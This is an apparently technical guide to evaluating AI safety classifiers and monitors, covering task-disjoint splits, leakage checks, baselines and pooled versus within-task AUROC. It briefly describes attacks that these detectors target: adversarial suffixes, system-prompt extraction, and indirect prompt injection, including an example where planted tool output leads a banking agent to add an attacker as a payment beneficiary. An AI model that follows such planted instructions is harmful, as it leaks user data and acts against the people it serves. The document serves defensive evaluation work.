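| Split | What is new in the test set | Claim it supports |
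|---|---|---|
| Random split of cases | Single prompts, steps or moments | The classifier works on more cases from the same trajectories and sources |
| Split by trajectory or source | Whole attempts, conversations or documents | It works on new attempts at familiar tasks |
| Task-disjoint split | A set of tasks | It works on new tasks from the same collection |
| Leave-one-task-out | Each task in turn | The same, with a result for every task |
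| Leave-one-dataset-out | Each dataset in turn | It works on data that other people collected, formatted and labelled |
| Leave-one-attack-family-out | Each method of attack in turn | It works on attack methods absent from training |

### From new cases to new attacks

A random split is weakest when cases come in clusters. For example, two camera images taken a moment apart in the same robot attempt are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a classifier can get the second right by recognising the attempt. Putting all images from an attempt in the same set prevents this. That is enough for a robot that will only do the jobs in its training data, but it doesn't test the classifier on new tasks.

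Some evaluators deliberately put every kind of attack on both sides of the split. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested a detector for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an algorithm optimises to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. They divided 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts into five folds, with all five attack families in every fold. The AUROC of 0.88 on LLaMA-2-7B therefore applies to new prompts from those five families. The detector has no trained weights, so seeing the families beforehand could only help set its threshold, which does not affect AUROC. A trained classifier could have learned the style of each family from the same split. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also ran a test that left out one attack at a time.

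Task-disjoint splits and leave-one-task-out support the same kind of claim. *SAFE* held out three of ten LIBERO tasks, which can be chosen in 120 ways. Leave-one-task-out would train ten detectors, each on nine tasks, and test each on the remaining one. Every task then contributes a result, which is useful when tasks are scarce, but the ten results are not independent because any two detectors share eight training tasks.

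Text classifiers often have no obvious equivalent of a task, so evaluators hold out datasets instead, as Fomin did. His results varied so widely between datasets that an average would poorly predict the result on any particular one. They also varied between models. On InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools, the probe caught 98.9 per cent of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

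Leaving an attack family out of training tests whether a classifier can catch a method of attack it has not seen. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Across four attack families, the detector caught an average of 99.98 per cent of attacks from families left out of training, with no false positives. All four families have the same goal, so the result supports a claim about new extraction methods but not about new kinds of harm.

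Safe cases don't belong to any attack family, so an evaluator who wants a false positive rate for unfamiliar traffic has to hold out sources of safe cases as well. A held-out attack family also has to be absent from the training data of every component. The detector that Nayan and colleagues built has two trained parts, a language model that scores single prompts and a graph network that scores groups of similar queries, so a family is unseen only if neither part was trained on it.

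### Building a task-disjoint split

1. Define the task key, which is the rule that decides whether two cases belong to the same task. For a robot, it might be the instruction together with the scene. For a software agent, it might be the template behind the assignment. Fix the key before seeing any results.
2. Group all variants under their key, including rewordings, translations, changed camera angles, and safe and unsafe versions of one scenario. Fomin merged two of his 18 datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both consist of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot with the same system prompt.
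3. Assign whole groups at random to training, validation and test. It helps to balance the three parts by domain and by share of unsafe cases, but not by breaking up a group.
4. Tune the classifier on validation tasks that are absent from the training part.
5. Repeat the procedure with several random assignments of tasks, retraining and retuning each time, and report the spread of the results.
6. Evaluate on the test tasks once, after fixing everything else. If the result leads to a change in the classifier, those tasks have become validation tasks and the next version needs new ones.

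The last two steps conflict if the developer revises the method between repeats, because a test task in one repeat is usually a training task in another. One solution is to set aside a final group of tasks, use the others for the repeats, and test on the final group only at the end.

*SAFE* tuned its detector on familiar tasks. This leaks nothing about the three reserved tasks, so the test remains fair, but it may favour settings that help the detector memorise the familiar tasks. Training on five of the seven familiar tasks and validating on the other two would favour settings that carry over to new tasks.

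The more serious mistake is to tune on the held-out results themselves. For his Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer where the probe reads activations by comparing accuracy on the held-out datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy ranged from 71.6 to 82.3 per cent across seven combinations of layer and position in the prompt, so the choice can matter a great deal. Picking the best of several held-out results makes the reported figure somewhat optimistic, even though no held-out prompt entered the training set.

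Nested cross-validation avoids both mistakes. For each outer test task *k*, the evaluator divides the remaining tasks into *J* inner folds and chooses the settings

*λ*ₖ = argmax over *λ* of (1/*J*) Σⱼ AUROCₖⱼ(*λ*)

where AUROCₖⱼ(*λ*) is the result on inner fold *j* for a classifier that trained with settings *λ* on neither fold *j* nor task *k*. The evaluator then retrains with *λ*ₖ on every task except *k*, computes the AUROC on task *k*, and averages these values over all *k*. The settings may differ from one outer task to the next, so the average describes the whole training procedure and not a single finished classifier.

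With ten tasks, three inner folds and 20 candidate settings, this takes 10 × (3 × 20 + 1) = 610 training runs, which is practical for a probe. Fomin reports that each of his folds took minutes with logistic regression, but warns that leaving out every dataset in turn could be impractical for classifiers that need compute-intensive fine-tuning. For those, one fixed set of validation tasks is a reasonable compromise.

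### Why each held-out task needs both classes

If a task has only safe or only unsafe cases, *mn* in the pair-counting formula is zero and the AUROC is undefined.

This can easily happen with few attempts per task. The eggplant task has a failure rate of 12 per cent, so ten independent attempts have a 28 per cent chance of including no failures (0.88¹⁰), and 50 attempts have a 0.2 per cent chance. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, even 50 attempts would include no failures about a third of the time.

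Leaving out single-class tasks without saying so distorts the average, because it removes the tasks that the policy finds very easy or very hard. The best remedy is to collect more cases by running more attempts or writing the missing safe or unsafe versions of the task. An evaluator shouldn't fill the gap with safe cases from a different task, because the classifier could then get a high AUROC by telling the two tasks apart.

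An evaluator who cannot get more data can still report one error rate at a fixed threshold. Of Fomin's 17 groups, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 42.8 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and flagged 17.4 per cent of the emails in the Enron corpus. These rates do not show whether the probe would score a harmful request in HarmBench higher than a harmless request in the same style.

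Fomin also computed a single AUROC, the 0.912 reported earlier, from all the held-out predictions together. Many of the pairs it compares contain a malicious prompt from one dataset and a benign prompt from another. The two scores in such a pair also come from different classifiers, since each dataset had its own, and may not be on the same scale.

Moving single-class tasks into the training set has its own risk. If every example of a task is unsafe, any feature that identifies the task also predicts the label, and the classifier may learn that feature.

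### The AgentDrift corpus and the DriftNet split

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a preprint, describes a corpus that meets the two-class requirement on almost every task. It contains 12,536 synthetic records of software agents working in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical administration. The unsafe cases are successful indirect prompt injections, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads and the agent follows them. In one, a user asks about a bank loan, and a fee lookup returns a fake policy with instructions to send customer information to an outside address. The agent then adds that address as a payment beneficiary.

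Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated all the records from 250 task templates, 50 per domain. The records fall into four categories, and 248 of the templates appear in all four. The corpus's default split is random within each category and domain, so every template occurs in the training, validation and test sets. Testing on this split measures performance on new trajectories for familiar tasks.

In a second preprint, *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) instead used the template as the task key, so that no template appears in more than one part. They say the public release includes this split, although the AgentDrift preprint lists an official split as future work. The training counts below are the corpus total minus the validation and test counts.

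| Category | Label | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | Unsafe | 4,008 | 753 | 775 |
| Ordinary task | Safe | 2,891 | 584 | 525 |
| Failed attack | Safe | 1,089 | 193 | 218 |
| Hard negative | Safe | 1,093 | 203 | 204 |
| Total | | 9,081 | 1,733 | 1,722 |

Their classifier, also called DriftNet, is a small neural network that reads a text embedding of each step and four features, such as whether the agent sent something to an address outside the user's known contacts. They trained 20 versions with random settings, picked the one with the highest F1 on the validation tasks, and ran it once on the test tasks with the threshold left at 0.5. It caught 763 of the 775 attacks and flagged 14 of the 947 safe trajectories, for an F1 of 0.983.

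They report F1 and flag rates rather than AUROC, but the operating point gives a lower bound on AUROC. A ROC curve never falls as the false positive rate (FPR) rises, so the area under it is at least TPR × (1 − FPR), where TPR is the true positive rate. Here that is 0.985 × 0.985, or about 0.97.

### What hard negatives and failed attacks test

A hard negative is a safe case that resembles an unsafe one. In one AgentDrift example, an agent summarises an email thread in which a colleague asks for a document to be forwarded to an audit address. The address belongs to the user's own company, and the agent does only what it was assigned. A classifier that reacts to words such as "audit" and "transfer" would flag this case. At least one term from a list of 26 suspicious keywords appears in 97.3 per cent of the hard negatives, compared with 71.0 per cent of successful attacks and 23.9 per cent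 of ordinary tasks.

In a failed attack, the agent reads the planted instruction and refuses to follow it. These cases test whether a classifier can distinguish an attempted attack from a successful one. Labelling them safe is a choice, and an operator who wants to know about every attempt would label them unsafe. The agent explains its refusal, in 54 words on average, which probably makes these cases easier to recognise than silent refusals.

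DriftNet flagged 6 of the 204 hard negatives and none of the 218 failed attacks. For comparison, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a logistic regression on six simple features, including the numbers of suspicious keywords and outside recipients. The regression flagged 17.0 per cent of failed attacks and 8.3 per cent of hard negatives, but caught only 57.9 per cent of successful attacks.

The same simple classifier flagged 9.0 per cent of ordinary tasks, so the hard negatives were no harder for it to classify. It relies mainly on whether the agent contacted an outside address, which happens in 53.7 per cent of attacks but only about 10 per cent of hard negatives and of ordinary tasks. The hard negatives therefore test a classifier's reliance on suspicious words much better than its reliance on outside addresses. A stricter set would include cases where users have good reason to send data outside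 their company, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to add.

Another way to build hard negatives is to match them to the unsafe cases on a known shortcut. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. They sampled benign prompts to match the perplexity of three attack families designed to read fluently. On the full benchmark, perplexity alone then had an AUROC within 0.04 of chance (0.5) for all six models they tested.

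An overall AUROC can hide a failure on hard negatives because it averages over all pairs of one attack and one safe case. In the DriftNet test set, hard negatives make up 204 of the 947 safe cases. A classifier that ranked every attack above all the other safe cases, but did no better than chance against hard negatives, would still have an AUROC of 0.89. An evaluator should also compute AUROC separately for attacks against each category of safe case.

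### Fewer tasks, and tasks that are new in name only

Each task reserved for testing leaves one fewer for training. A detector trained on seven LIBERO tasks may do worse on a new task than one trained on all ten, so the test may underestimate how well a final version trained on every task would do. Reserving fewer tasks reduces this problem but makes the estimate noisier. The estimate is also less precise than one would expect from the number of trajectories, because they come from far fewer tasks. AgentDrift has about 50 trajectories per template, so the 1,722 in the test set probably come from about 34 templates.

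Results can also shift for reasons unrelated to memorised tasks. The simple logistic regression had an F1 of 0.647 on the default split and 0.678 on the task-disjoint one, which should be harder. None of its six features identifies a template, so changing the templates was unlikely to lower its score much. The improvement probably comes from a different mix of test cases. DriftNet has a result for only one assignment of templates, so it is unclear how much its F1 would vary with another.

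A more serious problem is that a held-out group may differ from the training data in little more than name. AdvBench and HarmBench are separate datasets, but both contain direct requests for harmful help. When Fomin held out one at a time, the probe's accuracy on the pair was 71.1 per cent. When he removed the whole category from training, it fell to 44.6 per cent. For indirect injections, the same change only lowered accuracy from 62.3 to 61.6 per cent, so an evaluator can't assume that training on one dataset always improves accuracy on a related one.

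AgentDrift has a similar weakness despite its new templates. Each trajectory takes place in a "world" consisting of an invented user, company and list of contacts. In four of the five domains, the generation jobs for different categories mostly used separate sets of worlds, so a company's name often reveals the category. On the task-disjoint split, Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that a lookup that gives each test trajectory the most common training label for its world was right 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for always guessing the more common class.

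DriftNet's text embeddings include those names. DriftNet argues that world identity can't explain how well it locates the injected step within a trajectory, and that the lookup is too inaccurate to account for so few false alarms. Both points are reasonable, but DriftNet accepts that some of the trajectory-level F1 could come from recognising worlds. The attacks also repeat across templates. An address at the same fictitious domain appears in 28.9 per cent of the tool results that carry an injection, so a classifier could catch many attacks on new tasks by memorising that domain.

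Holding out tasks and worlds together would waste a lot of data. If an evaluator reserved 15 per cent of the templates and, independently, 15 per cent of the worlds, only about 2 per cent of trajectories would have both a new template and a new world, or roughly 280 test cases in AgentDrift. About 72 per cent would have neither and could go into training, and the evaluator would have to discard the remaining quarter. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend a less wasteful remedy, which is to replace names, companies and addresses with placeholders that preserve who is a contact and which addresses are external.

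## Checking for task leakage

Task leakage occurs when information about the test tasks reaches the classifier or its tuning, so the test score overstates performance on new tasks. Splitting by task removes the most obvious overlap between training and test data, but other overlap can remain, as with the repeated company names in AgentDrift. A high AUROC does not show whether leakage occurred, so an evaluator has to check for it separately.

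### How test tasks leak

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into three broad types. The training and test data may overlap, the model may use a feature that stands in for the answer, or the test data may come from a different population than the one the claim is about. The table applies these types to safety classifiers.

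| Route | Why the test score rises | Type of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | The classifier remembers a training case and gives its copy the same label | Overlap |
| Shared templates | Test cases resemble training cases more than cases from a new task would | Wrong population |
| Datasets that are all safe or all unsafe | Recognising the dataset is enough to predict the label | Stand-in feature |
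| Choosing layers or settings on the test tasks | The developer keeps the version that happens to suit those tasks | Overlap |
| Benchmark prompts in the training data of the classifier or its base model | The model has already met the test prompts | Overlap |

Shared templates count as leakage only when the claim is about new tasks. The other four routes can spoil a test of familiar tasks as well.

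### Scoring the classifier on two splits

The most direct check is to train and score the same classifier twice, once on a random split and once on a task-disjoint one. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), a single-author preprint, did this for a monitor of software agents. The monitor reads the record of an agent's calls to outside tools, such as a file reader or an email sender, and scores the session for signs of an attack. The data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark of 80 tasks with 605 ordinary sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In an attacked session, someone has altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. The task-disjoint split reserved 16 of the 80 tasks for the test.

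| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

The metadata are the name of each tool, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments (a number computed from the exact text the agent sent). The content features are sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of the arguments and responses as lists of numbers.

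Tool names can reveal the task because RAS-Eval has 34 tools and each task needs only some of them. A calendar task, for example, calls calendar tools. Under a random split, the classifier has seen examples of nearly every task, so recognising the task helps it predict the label if some tasks have a larger share of attacked sessions than others. The hash may help too, because models that complete the same ordinary task with identical arguments produce identical hashes, which a classifier could learn to treat as safe. Neither kind of knowledge helps on a new task. The attacks mostly change the content of the calls, not the choice of tools, so the metadata contain little direct evidence of an attack.

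The 0.640 is an average over three random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.106, so it may not be much better than chance. Zavrak also attributes it to one network architecture in one place and a different one in another, so the exact size of the metadata gap is somewhat uncertain.

Leakage may not explain all of a gap like this. The reserved tasks may be harder, and the classifier trains on 56 tasks under the task-disjoint split instead of 80. The choice of classifier also matters. On the task-disjoint split, a set of decision trees using the content features reached 0.975, compared with 0.891 for the network in the table.

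The comparison also misses any leak that affects both splits. In RAS-Eval, the ordinary sessions come from eight language models, but every attacked session comes from one of them, glm-4-flash. If the ordinary sessions were divided evenly among the eight, a classifier that only recognised glm-4-flash would flag every attacked session and an eighth of the ordinary ones, giving an AUROC of about 0.94 on either split. Zavrak found that the metadata could not identify glm-4-flash among the ordinary sessions (AUROC 0.41), but the content features might, and there were too few ordinary glm-4-flash sessions to test the monitor on that model alone. The 0.891 could therefore still be too high.

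Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of splitting their data in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Their probes read the activations of Qwen3 models working on hard mathematics problems, so the labels concern correct reasoning, not safety. Nearly every problem has four traces, each the written reasoning from one attempt. A trace split assigns traces to training or test at random, while a problem split keeps all traces of a problem together. If a random fifth of the traces went into the test set, more than 99 per cent of the test traces would have another trace of the same problem in training (1 − 0.2³). Subhnil and colleagues use the problem split for their main results and the trace split for comparison.

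In another part of the study, overlap between training and test data may have changed which of two probes looked better. Both were meant to find the step at which a failing trace becomes unrecoverable. The first was trained on how often continuations from each step reached the right answer, and the second only on whether the final answer was right. The first did better in an evaluation where about two-thirds of the test traces had been in its training data. On problems absent from that data, its advantage was statistically clear in only one of five runs, or in none when both probes also received statistics about the next token. These test sets were smaller, with 205 to 242 traces per run, which may explain part of the change. The second probe may also have been tested on traces it was trained on, but no record of its training data survives. A rule that used only the length of the trace beat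 both probes in both evaluations, so the overlap didn't affect that finding.

### Predicting the dataset from the features

Fomin compared familiar and held-out datasets using probes on four language models. For the familiar datasets, he used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a random fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts at a time.

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out |
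|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply 16.9. Both Qwen models score slightly higher than Llama in cross-validation but much lower on held-out datasets. An evaluator who relied on cross-validation could therefore have picked the wrong model and overestimated its performance.

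Using the official test sets would not have helped, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Six of the datasets provide an official test set, and the AUROC for Llama on these sets was 0.997. Accuracy on the Jayavibhav dataset was 94.5 per cent on its official test set and 69.1 per cent when the whole dataset was left out of training. For the SafeGuard dataset, the figures were 97.9 and 96.7 per cent.

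Fomin tested how recognisable the datasets were by training a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1 per cent of the time with the raw activations used for the 0.912 result, and 96.6 per cent of the time with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive for any one prompt. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14 per cent of the time. In datasets where every prompt has the same label, knowing the dataset is enough to know the label.

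High accuracy on this test shows that a shortcut is available, but the safety classifier may not be using it. Datasets differ in topic and style, so almost any informative set of features will tell them apart. A closer test is to see whether the safety classifier's weights depend on particular datasets. If *w*ⱼ is the weight on feature *j* and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after retraining without dataset *i*, Fomin computes

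*r*ⱼ = min over *i* of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ

A value near 1 means the weight hardly changes whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means the weight nearly vanishes when one of them is left out, and a negative value means it changes sign. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in each probe, 14 had a value below 0.5 for Llama and 22 for Gemma.

When Fomin removed the 14 features, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. This did not establish the cause of the gap, and he does not claim that the shortcuts cause it.

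He also tried seven remedies, without tuning them exhaustively. They included reweighting the datasets, balancing the classes, and adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the dataset. Their effects on held-out performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, so none came close to closing the gap.

Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset reduced accuracy the most, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied by dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of malicious instructions in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some directions that identify a dataset apparently also carry information about safety, so deleting them can remove that information too. Collecting safe and unsafe prompts from the same sources avoids this problem.

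The single-class datasets also make the 0.912 harder to interpret. Because of them, Fomin had to pool scores from different classifiers, which may not be on the same scale, and holding out a single-class dataset may itself shift the scale. For example, leaving out the 10,114 malicious prompts in Mosscap removes about a fifth of all malicious examples from training. The new classifier could then give lower scores in general, including to the malicious prompts it is tested on. Fomin weights the two classes equally in training, which should offset much of this effect. In cross-validation, the classifiers all train on nearly the same mix of prompts, so their scores are more comparable. Part of the 8.4-point gap for Llama may therefore come from pooling.

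Pooling is unlikely to explain the whole gap between cross-validation and held-out accuracy. The weighted gap was 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can also fall because all the scores have shifted, even if the classifier still separates the classes, so AUROC within each of these datasets would be better evidence.

### Trying baselines that know nothing about safety

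Some shortcuts are simple enough to test directly. An evaluator can train a basic classifier on one superficial feature, such as length or word counts, and score it on the same split as the safety classifier. If the basic classifier does equally well, the test provides no evidence that the safety classifier has learned more than that feature.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran baselines of this kind in *REACT*, a study of reasoning models. Their probe uses activations from near the start of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to predict whether the output will be unsafe. For each prompt, they paired a safe continuation with an unsafe one, so the prompt itself could not reveal the label. They had 467 pairs and tested on 46 of them.

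| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.500 |
| Activations early in the chain of thought | 0.698 |
| Length alone | 0.826 |
| Words in the chain of thought (TF-IDF) | 0.966 |

TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts, with more weight on words that appear in few other texts. TF-IDF and length both outperformed the probe, and Zhang and colleagues accept that they have not shown that the activations carry a cleaner signal than surface features.

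The comparison with TF-IDF is somewhat unfair to the probe, which predicts after a few tokens, while TF-IDF uses the whole text. Some of the words may also be legitimate evidence, since refusals and harmful instructions naturally use different vocabulary. A better-matched baseline would apply TF-IDF only to the tokens written before the probe predicts. With only 46 test pairs, the probe's AUROC also has a standard error of roughly 0.05.

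Another useful baseline is a classifier that sees only the beginning of the output. Zhang and colleagues also tested probes on held-out groups of data sources. Some sources had only safe examples, so the researchers paired each of these with unsafe examples from another source, HarmThoughts. For two of the pairings, the AUROC was 1.000 and 0.995, and the best probes read no further than the first or second token of the chain of thought. A token that early can hardly reveal whether the reasoning will become harmful. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to differences in source or format and warn against quoting the average AUROC over all six groups. For the larger of the two models they tested, that average is 0.927, and it falls to 0.891 without these two pairings.

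A probe looks better when it is compared with a weaker baseline. Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the activations only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than that of the best baseline without activations. Their probe for predicting correct answers reached 0.81 for both sizes of Qwen3. A set of decision trees using eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, so the probe did not meet the required margin. A logistic regression on the same features did worse than the trees, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe look better.

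A probe that fails to beat a baseline may still rely on different features. Subhnil and colleagues removed the part of the probe's score that was predictable from five simple variables, including trace length and problem difficulty. The AUROC fell to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger, so the probe has some information beyond those five variables. Both this method and the baselines account only for shortcuts that the evaluator has thought of, so they would miss a distinctive writing style unless someone measured it.

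### Shuffling the labels

An evaluator can also randomise the labels and rerun the entire procedure, including the choice of layers and settings. The labels then have no real relationship to the data, so the AUROC should average 0.5 over many repetitions. A higher average suggests a leak, and the kind of leak it indicates depends on how the labels were randomised.

| Randomisation, done before splitting | Likely meaning of an average AUROC above 0.5 |
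|---|---|
| Shuffle labels across all cases | Test results influenced the choice of settings, or the code has an error |
| Shuffle labels within each task | The classifier recognises tasks and uses their shares of unsafe cases |
| Give each task one random label | Cases from the same task, or close copies, are on both sides of the split |

Shuffling across all cases can measure how much an evaluator gains by choosing settings on the test tasks. Suppose a developer tries seven layers, none of them predictive, and each test AUROC has a standard error of 0.03. If the seven results are independent, the best will average about 0.54. In practice, neighbouring layers give similar results, so the gain is probably smaller.

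Shuffling the labels within each task keeps that task's share of unsafe cases but removes any connection between the label and what happened in the session. Doing this on the random split of RAS-Eval would show roughly how much of the metadata classifier's score of 0.898 came from recognising tasks.

Giving each task one random label tests whether the split leaks task identity. If examples are split at random, a classifier can do well by memorising which label each task received. That doesn't help when no task appears in both the training and test sets, so the average score should then be 0.5. With only 16 test tasks, scores will vary widely between runs, so the evaluator needs many runs to estimate the average.

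A classifier could score 0.5 on all three tests and still rely on a stand-in feature. One that recognises glm-4-flash would lose its advantage on shuffled labels, as a sound classifier would, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and that feature too. Shuffling also cannot show whether the base model was trained on the test prompts.

### Searching for near-duplicates

The simplest search looks for identical texts, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. Zhang and colleagues found no matches between their training and evaluation prompts this way. Subhnil and colleagues found none between their 35,854 problems and three mathematics benchmarks. Both acknowledge that the method would miss a reworded copy.

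Comparing short sequences of words catches light edits, and comparing embeddings catches many paraphrases. The evaluator should then read the closest pairs, since no similarity cut-off is right for every dataset. Two prompts from one template may look quite different if their names and details differ. A hard negative is a safe prompt that looks like a duplicate of an unsafe one, so the evaluator should keep both.

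Fomin searched his datasets with embeddings and found that 10.5 per cent of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset. All the copies were benign. When one dataset is held out, the copy in the other stays in the training data, so holding out a dataset doesn't eliminate this leakage, as Fomin writes that it does. Removing the copies would probably lower the held-out results, which fits his expectation that it would widen the gap.

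### Writing new prompts

Searching for duplicates requires the training data, which guard model developers often keep private. An outside evaluator can instead compare results on public prompts with results on newly written ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. For the nine models with separate results for each set, accuracy was 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

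These figures need adjusting because about 62 per cent of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93 per cent of the new ones (135 of 145). A model that lets almost everything through will therefore score much worse on the new set, even if it is equally good at detecting harm in both. The last two columns below were calculated from the accuracies Young reports, and their ranges cover every possible result on the ten new benign prompts.

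| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

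The adjustment makes little difference to the results for the first three models, which caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts than of the public ones, but it removes the apparent decline for LlamaGuard-3-8B. That model caught about a fifth of the harmful public prompts and a similar share of the new ones, so its 26-point loss of accuracy reflects the mix of prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young singles out as the model that generalises best, lost little accuracy but caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set.

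The large declines may have occurred because the guard models had already seen the public prompts or because the new prompts are harder. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, such as malware, while many of the new ones present an attack as ordinary business or research. In one, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database. That message alone gives a guard model little basis for blocking it, and some evaluators might label it safe. Young says that the results can't prove contamination and that a difference in the type of prompt could also explain them.

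An evaluator could separate the two explanations by writing new prompts that match the public ones in topic, directness and style. A large drop in performance on these would be much stronger evidence of prior exposure. Each harmful prompt should have a harmless counterpart, so that the evaluator can compute AUROC on both the public and new sets. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of harmful prompts in each set. The new prompts also have to stay private, because developers may train later models on anything published.

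## Separating within-task from pooled discrimination

Even without leakage, a classifier can get a high AUROC on new tasks just by recognising which tasks are risky. Suppose a software agent often deletes the wrong files when it cleans up a disk but rarely does so when it edits a report. A classifier that has learned this pattern will give a high score to every attempt at a new clean-up job, including the safe ones. In a test set that contains both kinds of task, unsafe attempts will then tend to score higher than safe ones, even if the classifier can't tell safe clean-ups from unsafe ones. A task-disjoint split doesn't prevent this, because the features that make a task risky often appear in both training and test tasks.

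### Splitting the pairs

AUROC compares every unsafe case with every safe one, so an evaluator can separate the pairs that share a task from the pairs that don't. If task *t* has *m*ₜ unsafe and *n*ₜ safe cases, there are (Σₜ *m*ₜ)(Σₜ *n*ₜ) pairs in total, and Σₜ *m*ₜ*n*ₜ of them share a task. Pooled AUROC is therefore a weighted average of the two groups:

AUROC(pooled) = *w* · AUROC(same task) + (1 − *w*) · AUROC(different tasks)

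*w* = Σₜ *m*ₜ*n*ₜ / [(Σₜ *m*ₜ)(Σₜ *n*ₜ)]

If all *T* tasks have the same number of safe cases and the same number of unsafe cases, *w* is 1/*T*, so same-task pairs make up a third of the total with three tasks and 0.2 per cent with 500. If the tasks are equally large but differ in their share of unsafe cases, *w* is less than 1/*T*.

Suppose task A has 90 unsafe and 10 safe cases, task B has 10 unsafe and 90 safe cases, and the classifier scores every case in A at 0.8 and every case in B at 0.2.

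| Pairs | Number | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both cases from A | 900 | 450 |
| Both cases from B | 900 | 450 |
| Unsafe from A, safe from B | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Unsafe from B, safe from A | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the within-task AUROC is 0.5 because the classifier gives every attempt at the same task the same score. A threshold of 0.5 gives a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent. These rates look respectable, but the operator would stop every attempt at task A and none at task B.

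Pooling can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose the unsafe case in one task scores 0.9 and the safe case 0.7, while in another task they score 0.6 and 0.2. The classifier ranks the unsafe case higher in both tasks. Pooling the data gives four pairs of one unsafe and one safe case, and the classifier misranks one of them because the unsafe case at 0.6 scores below the safe case at 0.7. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75. Separating the safe cases from the unsafe ones would take a different threshold for each task.

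Medical statisticians encountered both distortions in studies that combine patients from several hospitals. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a diagnostic marker that was equally accurate at two centres but gave higher readings at one of them. The pooled ROC curve was better than the curve for either centre when 36 per cent of people at one centre and 83 per cent at the other had the disease, but worse when the share was 50 per cent at both. An evaluator who has only the pooled figure can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

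Giving every task the same share of unsafe cases removes the first distortion. A random unsafe case is then as likely to come from any given task as a random safe case is, so a score that depends only on the task has a pooled AUROC of exactly 0.5. Zhang and colleagues did this in REACT by pairing a safe and an unsafe continuation of each prompt. Balancing doesn't remove the second distortion, because scores can still be higher on one task than on another.

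### Averaging over tasks

The direct solution is to compute an AUROC for each task and average the results. Single-class tasks have to be excluded, and the evaluator must choose how to weight the rest.

Weighting tasks by their number of pairs gives the same-task term in the formula above, but it favours tasks with many attempts and those with an even mix of outcomes. If each task had 100 attempts, the cube-stacking task from *SAFE*, where the robot failed 57 per cent of the time, would contribute 2,451 pairs, while the eggplant task, where it failed 12 per cent of the time, would contribute 1,056. Weighting tasks equally measures performance on a typical task, but a task with two unsafe cases then counts as much as one with 50.

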